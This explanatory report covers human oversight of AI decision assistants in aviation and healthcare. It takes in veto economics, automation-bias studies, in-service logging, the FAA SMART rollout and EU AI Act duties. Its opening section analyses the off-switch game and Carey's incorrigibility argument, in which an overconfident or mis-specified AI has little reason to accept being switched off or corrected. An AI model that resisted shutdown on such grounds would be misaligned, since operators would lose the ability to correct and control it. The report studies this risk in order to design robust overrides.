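MCAS and Auto GCAS follow rules about authority that their designers wrote. An assistant that estimates what the operator wants might have an incentive to accept being overruled even without such a rule. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when this would happen. The paper builds on their cooperative game in which a machine is not told what the person wants.

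The machine is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the machine has only a range of possible values and their probabilities. It has three options:

- act immediately, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the machine off

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is greater, so on average it is never worth less than either other option. It is worth more whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

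Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to load the route to B. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the captain and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Loading it immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Letting the captain decide first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she will stop the action whenever it is wrong. The assistant gains 4 by leaving her in control, and would lose that gain if it disabled her off switch.

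The result weakens if she makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e. The same calculation for a more confident assistant gives:

| Assistant's confidence that the action is right | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the captain errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% of the time |
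| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% of the time |

In this example, the machine gains by deferring only while the captain is less likely than the machine to be wrong. A very confident assistant therefore has almost no reason to defer to an ordinary person. The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when the stakes are small, but it reaches the same broad conclusion and recommends that designers avoid making machines too certain of what people want.

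The machine's confidence is a poor guide to who should prevail, however, when its model is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey argued that errors in the machine's model of the person can remove its reason to accept being switched off. For example, the diversion formula that left out crosswind could make the assistant 99% sure of a preference the captain does not have, leaving it little reason to listen to her when it needs correction.

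The game also assumes that switching the machine off and waiting are both harmless, and that the person knows the value of the action. Disconnecting an assistant during an automatic landing is not harmless, and a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot answer. The result is a reason to build uncertainty into an assistant, but the assistant still needs an override that works regardless of what it has calculated. Designers should build that override outside the part of the software that learns.

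### When a veto makes results worse

Deferring to the operator might make an assistant's results worse. Suppose that out of 1,000 suggestions an assistant makes, 900 are good and 100 are bad. The operator can veto any of them, and she vetoes 5% of the good ones. Assume that vetoing good advice and accepting bad advice are equally harmful.

| Share of bad advice she catches | Good advice vetoed | Bad advice accepted | Joint error |
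|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 | 40 | 8.5% |
| 45% | 45 | 55 | 10% |
| 30% | 45 | 70 | 11.5% |
| No veto | 0 | 100 | 10% |

The operator and the assistant do better together than the assistant would alone if the operator catches more than 45% of the bad advice, and worse if she catches less. At 45%, the 45 bad suggestions she stops are offset by the 45 good ones she rejects.

As the assistant improves, the operator's veto becomes harder to justify on error counts alone. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, only 10 suggestions in 1,000 are bad. An operator who catches all 10 but also vetoes 5% of the good suggestions prevents 10 errors and adds about 50. To break even, she would have to cut her wrong vetoes to about 1% of the good suggestions.

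But the two errors are seldom equally harmful in safety-critical work. If the captain wrongly rejects A and flies to B, her passengers still land safely, but if she accepts a route that breaks the fuel reserve, they might not. When accepting bad advice is ten times as harmful as vetoing good advice, the break-even point for the 90% assistant falls from 45% to 4.5%. For the 99% assistant, it is about 50%. The veto can then be worth keeping even if it increases the total number of mistakes.

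*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Many of the tasks were not safety-critical, and the analysis did not give more weight to the most harmful errors, as a hospital or airline would.

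### Experiments with planted errors

Over-reliance means accepting a suggestion that the operator should have rejected. Researchers measure how often operators catch wrong suggestions by planting some among right ones. Designers cannot get this rate from the acceptance rate, because operators should accept good advice.

In an early study using conventional warnings, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed professional airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not confirm. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there.

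Recent studies have found similar behaviour in clinicians using AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
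|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These differences overstate the harm compared with having no assistant, because the right suggestions probably also raised the scores in the middle column. The most experienced group's 46% is just above the break-even point in the veto example, but these radiologists also departed from correct suggestions much more than 5% of the time. If all errors were equally serious, the veto would therefore have done more harm than good.

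In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by about 3 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by about 11 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

Assistants built on language models raise the same problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. One group saw correct advice from a language model, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group averaged 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice and use other sources. General training in AI was evidently not enough to protect them from the model's errors.

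### What reduced over-reliance

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but they did not help much in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Some clinicians saw images that highlighted the areas behind the model's prediction. When the model was biased, these areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians. Biased predictions still lowered accuracy by about 9 points with explanations, compared with 11 points without them, and the difference was not statistically significant. An explanation is useful only if the operator can check it faster than she could solve the problem herself. She can do this for "A ranks first because its runway is open" if she can look up the runway's status, but she may not be able to do it for a coloured patch on a scan.

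Making people think before they see an AI's answer can reduce over-reliance on it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on choices about healthier meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. All three methods reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the methods need testing on professionals.

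Training can help if it includes failures by the assistant. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, engineering students learned to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic fault-finder. Those who had seen the fault-finder make mistakes during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could. Some still followed a wrong diagnosis. For a diversion assistant, an instructor could plant a closed runway or an outdated fuel figure in a simulator session, then show the crew which check would have revealed it.

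Adding a second person is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews of students made about as many of these errors as people working alone. Both members can look at the same screen and assume the other has checked it. Giving them different jobs would probably be better, with one pilot reading the suggestion while the other checks fuel and runway data from a separate source.

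### Authority and the means to use it

Many developers and regulators treat final human authority as the main answer to misalignment. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* concludes that keeping this authority appears to be the best way to optimise safety and performance. There are good reasons to let the operator prevail, since she may know of a blocked runway or a fire on board that the assistant has not taken into account, and she has to answer for the result. However, the HAIKU trials did not compare prototypes under human authority with versions in which the assistant prevailed, so they cannot show that human authority is safest.

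An operator with the authority to decide also needs the means to use it. In the 1990s the aviation researcher Charles Billings argued that the human must be in command, that to be in command they must be involved, and that to be involved they must be informed. The EUROCONTROL paper repeats this argument. Gaube and colleagues state that a person can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. For example, a captain may have a veto button but only ten seconds to decide and no fuel figures on the screen.

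The EUROCONTROL paper describes a possible legal double bind for operators. After an accident, a court may ask an operator why she did not recognise bad advice or why she did not follow good advice. If she expects to be asked why she rejected advice, she may accept suggestions she doubts. The paper proposes trying out hypothetical cases with lawyers before real ones arise. Airlines could also record what the assistant showed and when, and which data it used, so that investigators can judge the decision by what the crew could have known.

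Operators need final authority over most decisions, but that authority is not enough to make an assistant safe. Before relying on a veto, a buyer should ask how often operators caught the assistant's errors in realistic tests, how often they vetoed it wrongly, and how much time they needed. If operators cannot catch the errors that matter, the maker has to prevent those errors by other means, such as separate software that checks the hard limits, or remove the function.

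The captain should usually be able to override even a hard limit. If she misreads the fuel figure and orders the assistant to fly to C, it should refuse to load the route on a single press and show the measured fuel beside the reserve. She will probably see her mistake. If she means to use the reserve because there is a fire on board, a second, clearly worded confirmation should let her load the route. The extra press takes a second or two and distinguishes a mistaken order from a deliberate one.

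If nobody in the cockpit can give an order, the fourth rule can extend to the choice of airport. Garmin's Autoland, which entered service on small aircraft in 2020, can select an airport and land there when the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, and a pilot who recovers can switch it off. Autoland does many of the same tasks as the diversion assistant, but it needs authority to act because there may be no captain able to disagree.

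## Checking alignment once the assistant is in service

An assistant can pass every test before approval and still become misaligned with its operators' goals later. The maker may release a new version, or a weather supplier may change its data. The airline may open routes over mountains, and crews who once checked every suggestion may stop checking. A single flight rarely reveals such a change, so an airline or hospital has to keep records from many shifts and have somebody read them.

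### What to record

Five items are enough to reconstruct most disagreements between an operator and an assistant.

| Item | Example from the diversion | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestion | A first, B second, C removed for fuel, with the wind and fuel figures used | Whether the ranking followed from the data the software had |
| The operator's response | Rejected A and chose B after 40 seconds | Whether she made a decision or the time simply ran out |
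| Her reason | "Airport problem" | Whether she disputed the goals or the facts |
| The outcome | Landed at B with fuel above the reserve, 20 passengers stranded | Whether the assistant's predictions came true |
| The software version | Version 4.2, with w set to 0.2 | Whether a change in the software explains a change in the results |

The first item has to include the options the assistant left out, because a log of only what was on the screen would make it look as if the crew had no better choice. The version should cover the databases and any personal settings as well as the program, since a new wind feed can change a ranking as much as new code can.

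Operators will give honest reasons only if they don't expect to be punished for them. A captain who thinks her manager will read "I misread the fuel" may press "other" instead. European law on reporting aviation occurrences limits when employers can punish staff for honest mistakes they report, and an airline could apply the same principle to these records.

Reviewers need to interpret outcomes carefully, because the record contains only the outcome of the option the crew chose. If the crew reject A and land safely at B, nobody learns how the landing at A would have gone. A bad decision can also turn out well. A crew who use part of the fuel reserve to reach C will usually land without incident, and a log of outcomes would count that flight as a success. Reviewers should therefore judge each decision by what the crew and the assistant could have known at the time.

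A log of suggestions also omits the occasions when the assistant should have made a suggestion but did not. Hospitals have had this problem with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model on patients at one American hospital system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Counting how doctors responded to the alerts would not have revealed the missed cases, which the researchers found by starting with the patients who developed sepsis.

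### Two teams with the same acceptance rate

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to take from such records, but a high rate does not prove that operators and the assistant agree, though managers may be tempted to think it does. Suppose two teams each receive 100 suggestions, 90 sound and 10 unsound.

| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 78 | 70 |
| Unsound suggestions accepted | 2 | 10 |
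| Sound suggestions rejected | 12 | 20 |
| Unsound suggestions rejected | 8 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Right decisions | 86 | 70 |

Both teams accept 80% of the suggestions, but team X rejects eight of the ten unsound ones and team Y rejects none. Team Y's 20 rejections were all mistakes, even though they look like independent judgment.

A team that accepted everything would be right 90 times, more often than either team. As with the operator's veto, whether team X's checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose rejecting a sound suggestion does 1 unit of harm and accepting an unsound one does k units. Team X's errors then do 12 + 2k units of harm, while accepting everything does 10k, so team X does better whenever k is greater than 1.5. Team Y's errors do 20 + 10k units, which is worse than accepting everything for any k. Team Y's manager should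 find out why the crews reject good advice before asking them to be more sceptical.

None of this is visible until someone judges which suggestions were sound. One practical method is to have experienced operators review a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions without knowing what the crew did or how the flight ended. Among 60 accepted suggestions from each team, reviewers would expect to find one or two unsound ones for team X and seven or eight for team Y, so a modest sample would usually be enough to tell the teams apart. It would not be enough to rule out rare errors. If reviewers found no unsound suggestions among 60, the true share could still be about 5%, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the sample size.

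Airport security can get right answers without a panel because its X-ray machines sometimes insert the image of a weapon into a picture of an ordinary bag. The machines then record whether the screener spots it. Nobody should plant a false fuel figure on a real flight, but an airline can also use errors planted in simulator training as a measurement if it compares the results from year to year.

### SMART's first weeks

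Questions about records became a public dispute in the United States in autumn 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had begun using a planning tool called SMART. The agency's pre-launch fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a cloud-based "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, predicts where too many flights will converge, and recommends routes and departure times. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

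The startup Air Space Intelligence designed the tool. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the company developed it under a broader 12-year, $875 million contract that it won in June. The U.S. Department of Transportation also describes a companion system, FMDS, that managers at the FAA's command centre will use to adjust flight schedules and trajectories.

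The rollout moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 September | The FAA starts using SMART for flights at Washington's three main airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask for a pause, and for answers by 19 October |
| 13 October | House Democrats ask Congress's audit office to examine the software |
| 10 November | The FAA extends SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres |
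| 24 November | A group of 24 House Democrats asks for proof of validation by 30 November |

The October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), describes a 90-day evaluation that was to come before any nationwide deployment. Counted from the launch, the 90 days end on 20 December. The FAA expanded SMART after 50 days. It may have had good reasons to move early, but results from the last 40 days cannot have informed the decision. The lawmakers had asked what data the evaluation would track, which measures would define success and who would judge them. Both Ryan and Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, noted that the FAA's announcement of the expansion did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

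*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that Representative Don Beyer had "a good conversation" with the FAA's head, which eased some of his worries. A week later, he still joined the call for a pause (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). In their letter of 24 November, House Democrats wrote that they had still received no "substantive information" to prove that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace.

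Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. The agency ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials blamed ageing equipment. Good records are as useful for clearing an assistant as for finding fault with it. If investigators can see every output and where it went, they can rule the assistant out in hours.

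### Who can refuse a SMART recommendation

Specialists at a centre in Washington review the data and send SMART recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to the facilities that handle the airspace concerned. In Ryan's and Pope's accounts, local managers then decide whether to act. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting the technology site Ars Technica, reports that local air traffic controllers decide.

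A manager may accept a reroute because the facility as a whole has room for the traffic, while the controller who would handle it knows that one more aircraft would make her sector too busy. She can refuse an instruction that would bring two aircraft too close together, since separation is her responsibility. It is less clear that she can refuse a reroute merely because it makes her work harder to manage. The lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their facility's leadership has accepted it, and how the FAA documents such an override.

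In an interview quoted in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, said of the tool's human users that "they are the decider, they are the judge." People are involved at four stages, and his answer does not specify which of them decides.

It also affects what an acceptance rate would mean. The following numbers are invented.

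| Stage | Recommendations remaining |
|---|---|
| The software produces | 100 |
| Specialists in Washington forward | 70 |
| The command centre passes on | 65 |
| Local managers adopt | 52 |
| Controllers carry out | 50 |

Managers here adopt 52 of the 65 recommendations they see, or 80%, but only half of what the software proposed reaches an aircraft. An official could truthfully report either figure, and the two would give very different impressions of how well the tool's goals match its users' goals.

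The 30 recommendations that the specialists discard may be the most informative. If they reject most of them because the new route would overload a short-staffed sector, the software is giving too little weight to controllers' workload. A log that began at the local facility would omit these refusals. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA records accepted and overridden recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log or something similar. A useful log would record refusals at every stage, with the reason and the role of the person who refused.

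The lawmakers say the people who could supply those reasons had little part in preparing the tool. According to their 9 October letter, some frontline safety workers learned of the rollout only days ahead and others were not told at all. The separate letter to the audit office, quoted by Ortutay and Funk, says the workforce "apparently had little to no input into SMART's development". The lawmakers were relaying complaints, which the FAA may dispute. They also asked whether the FAA had consulted the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, which has warned of a staff shortage for more than a decade. A shortage makes records more important, because busy controllers in the MUFASA experiment accepted more suggestions than less busy ones.

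The letter also cites a White House memorandum that classifies AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies using such AI must test it before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review, and train its operators sufficiently. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had applied this classification to SMART and requested the written decision if it had not.

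### What the reported savings measure

According to the FAA's announcement of 10 November, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, and each had on average arrived 10 minutes sooner and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. The total savings were about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons. SMART helped reroute an average of between three and four flights a day over 50 days. Ortutay and Funk also report that one flight from Tampa to Dallas arrived 42 minutes sooner.

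These results are encouraging but narrow, because an average over rerouted flights leaves out every other aircraft. If sending the 180 flights through a busier sector had delayed 600 others by three minutes each, those delays would have totalled 30 hours and cancelled out the time saved. Nothing suggests that this happened, but to rule it out an evaluator would need figures for all the affected traffic. The evaluator would also need to know what the savings are measured against, since a flight can look ten minutes faster than its original plan when a controller would have given it a shortcut anyway.

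Saving time and fuel is chiefly a goal of airlines and passengers. The controllers in the Project Bluebird study also wanted to give as few instructions as possible. The published figures don't cover the number of instructions, the controllers' workload or how often aircraft came closer together than planned. A reroute that saved ten minutes but required six extra instructions from a controller would appear in the FAA's total as a pure gain.

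SMART's approach to storms shows where the goals might conflict. Ortutay and Funk report from a government fact sheet that the FAA now closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could use. SMART predicts those gaps so that planners can send traffic through them. This uses airspace more efficiently, but it may also remove some of the spare room that controllers rely on when a storm moves unexpectedly, because several aircraft need new routes at once if a narrow corridor closes. An evaluation could test this by comparing controllers' workload, as well as delays, on stormy days with and without the tool.

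Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told the same reporters that there has "got to be a way to verify and validate what it's doing". Verifying alignment would mean publishing at least the refusals and the reasons for them alongside the savings.

### What two decades of ignored alerts teach

Hospitals have long counted how often clinicians reject warnings from software. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous interaction with another drug, and the doctor must accept or override the warning. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not from AI. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) combined later studies of interaction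 alerts and still found an override rate of about 90%.

The override rate is 100% minus the acceptance rate, so it misleads in the same way. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2018), reviewers also judged whether overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode about 73% of the alerts, and about 60% of those overrides were appropriate. For every 100 alerts, clinicians therefore dismissed about 44 rightly and 29 wrongly.

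The two groups of alerts need opposite remedies. The 44 were a nuisance, and the hospital should remove as many of them as it can. The 29 were warnings that should have changed the prescription. If the hospital could remove only the 44, 56 alerts would remain and clinicians would override 29 of them, or 52%. The override rate would fall by 21 percentage points without any change in clinicians' behavior. If the hospital instead made every alert harder to dismiss, the rate might fall just as far, but partly because clinicians accepted warnings that did not apply to their patients.

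Wrongly overriding alerts appears to be dangerous. In a 2018 study of intensive care units, Wong, Amato and colleagues found that actual or potential harm from a drug was about six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. A hospital that records the reasons for overrides can look for the alerts that account for most of the inappropriate ones and redesign those alerts first.

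### AI Consult at Penda Health

A study at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, tracked clinical errors together with ignored warnings from an assistant built on a language model. The assistant, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes for mistakes during a visit, but the clinician still makes the decision. It shows green when it finds no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may choose to read, and red for a warning the clinician must view before going on.

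*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had an AI tool called AI Consult and others did not. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits from the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions. For example, if 30 in 100 visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, about 25 in 100 would contain one with it.

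The researchers also measured the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a serious (red) warning unresolved. The rate was roughly 35% to 40% when the study began. It later fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed near 40% among those for whom the software ran without showing its results.

Penda had changed both the tool and its rollout. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, which busy clinicians seldom did, so the newer one ran automatically at key points in the visit. Managers then measured how each clinician used it, colleagues coached those who were ignoring warnings, and the clinics recognised good use. The improvement therefore came from the software and the coaching together, and a hospital that bought the same model and only switched it on should expect a smaller improvement.

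The doctors' separate ratings showed that errors fell along with ignored warnings, which makes it more likely that the coaching improved care. The fall in ignored warnings would be weak evidence alone, because coaching people to clear red warnings could teach them to obey the tool even when it was wrong, or to reword their notes until the colour changed. The share of visits in which the tool's first check of the draft notes came back red also fell, from about 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

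Some doubts remain. The reviewers worked from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records, so part of the gain may reflect better records rather than better care. Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not differ significantly from other patients in how they reported feeling afterwards. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study. PATH, a global health organisation, planned a randomised trial with Penda to gather the evidence on patients' outcomes that the first study could not provide.

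### After the records reveal a mismatch

Before anyone acts on an apparent mismatch, they have to check whether it could be due to chance. Suppose an airline's crews divert 25 times a month and, on average, reject the assistant's first choice because of weather in two of them. In the month after a software update, they do so six times. If nothing had changed, six or more such rejections would occur by chance in only about 1.2% of months. That is rare enough to justify a closer look, but it is less striking if the airline tracks ten different reasons, because the chance that at least one of them will look this unusual in a given month is then about 11%.

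The airline can contain the problem before it knows the cause. It could return to the previous version of the assistant, or keep the list of airports but sort it by distance instead of by the suspect score. Removing the assistant altogether may do more harm than either, because crews would have to search by hand. The airline should decide beforehand who can take these measures, and a duty manager should be able to take them at night without the maker's permission.

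The assistant's maker and every other airline flying the same version need to know about the problem. Under European law, organisations must report certain safety occurrences to their authority within 72 hours of learning of them. If they find a safety risk, they must give a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally finish the analysis within three months. Six cases in which crews sensibly rejected the assistant's advice and landed safely may not meet the threshold for a compulsory report. The airline should file a voluntary report anyway, since another crew might accept the same advice.

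To find the cause, investigators can run the six cases through the old and new versions with exactly the data recorded on the night. If both give the same ranking, the update is not the cause, and they should look at the season, the routes or the crews. If the rankings differ, they can change one component at a time until the difference disappears. Suppose they find that the update brought a new wind feed, which reports average wind and leaves out gusts, so the assistant treated B as calmer than it was. In that case, the assistant's goals matched the crews' goals, and the problem was inaccurate wind data.

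A repair can change the goal statement or the model. A hurried repair might lower w, the weight on stranded passengers, from 0.5 to 0.2. In the earlier example, A's total would then be 26 and B's 29, so A, with the lower total, would return to the top and the complaints would stop. But A would also rank first on calm nights, when the airline and its crews might both prefer B. The right repair here is to restore the gust data and leave w alone. If the investigators had instead found that the formula had no term for crosswind, the feed would not need repair. The goal statement would need a new term, and crews should be consulted on its weight.

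**Retest.** The six cases alone are a poor test because the engineers designed the repair around them. The new version should also be tested on past diversions that nobody used in making it, much as the Bluebird assessors kept their exercises from the developers. Reviewers can then concentrate on every ranking that changed. Some changes will be improvements, but others may be new mismatches. The repair needs a new approval if it alters a hard limit or falls outside the range of settings the regulator approved.

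The airline should tell crews what was wrong, from which date, and what the assistant will now do differently. Some will have learned by now to distrust any suggestion of B in windy weather. That habit protected them while the fault lasted, but it will make them reject good advice after the repair. A simulator example will correct this distrust better than a line in the release notes. The pilots who reported the problem should hear what became of their reports, or they will stop giving reasons. The airline should keep watching weather rejections for several months, because at 25 diversions a month it will take that long to confirm that the rate has fallen back.

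### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns much of this into law for what it calls high-risk systems. Its main duties on oversight and monitoring are:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Maker | Build the system so that it automatically logs events over its lifetime |
| 14 | Maker | Let people understand its limits, watch for over-reliance, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
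| 26 | Organisation using it | Give oversight to competent, trained people with authority, monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a risk, and keep logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Maker | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Maker | Report serious incidents, in general within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died |

These articles require logs and an override but set no minimum for how well oversight must work. A hospital could train its staff, install a stop button and keep every log without finding out whether its doctors catch wrong suggestions. Article 14 requires makers to help overseers stay aware of over-reliance, but the experiments with planted errors showed that awareness is a weak defence. The Act also does not require makers to record an operator's reason for rejecting a suggestion, so a buyer who wants reasons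 recorded should put that in the contract.

The scope of these duties depends on the field. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies them directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. For those devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already requires reports of physical harm. The Act does not cover AI used solely for military purposes.

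Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements, including logging and human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements do not include the monitoring and incident-reporting duties in Articles 26, 72 and 73, so for a cockpit assistant these duties depend on aviation law.

EASA has started to write the missing detail in NPA 2025-07, a proposal published in November 2025 and open for comment until February 2026. It sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI at Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (teaming), covering how a maker assures the quality of its data and model, designs the system for human use, and assesses ethical risks. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to add these specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The proposals are not binding until the rules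 are final. But EASA had already asked makers in its 2024 concept paper to identify the data they need to record and to use it for continuous safety assessment, so a maker starting now has little excuse for putting off the recorder.

The 2024 text of the Act applied the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A hospital buying an assistant should get the supplier to state in writing which date it is working to, but the hospital has no reason to wait until then to start keeping records.

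The Act does not ban language models from safety-critical systems, although *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* interprets it that way. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation, and using a particular type of model in safety-critical work is not among them. A separate chapter places duties on the makers of general-purpose models but does not stop other companies from building those models into high-risk products. The prohibition most relevant to the assistants described here covers software that infers people's emotions at work. It exempts medical and safety uses, and under the Act's preamble, detecting fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents does not count as inferring emotion.

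Article 15 is a more serious obstacle, because it requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. A model that sometimes outputs a runway that doesn't exist will have difficulty meeting that standard if it chooses the airport, and less difficulty if it only turns a crew's words into settings that they confirm.
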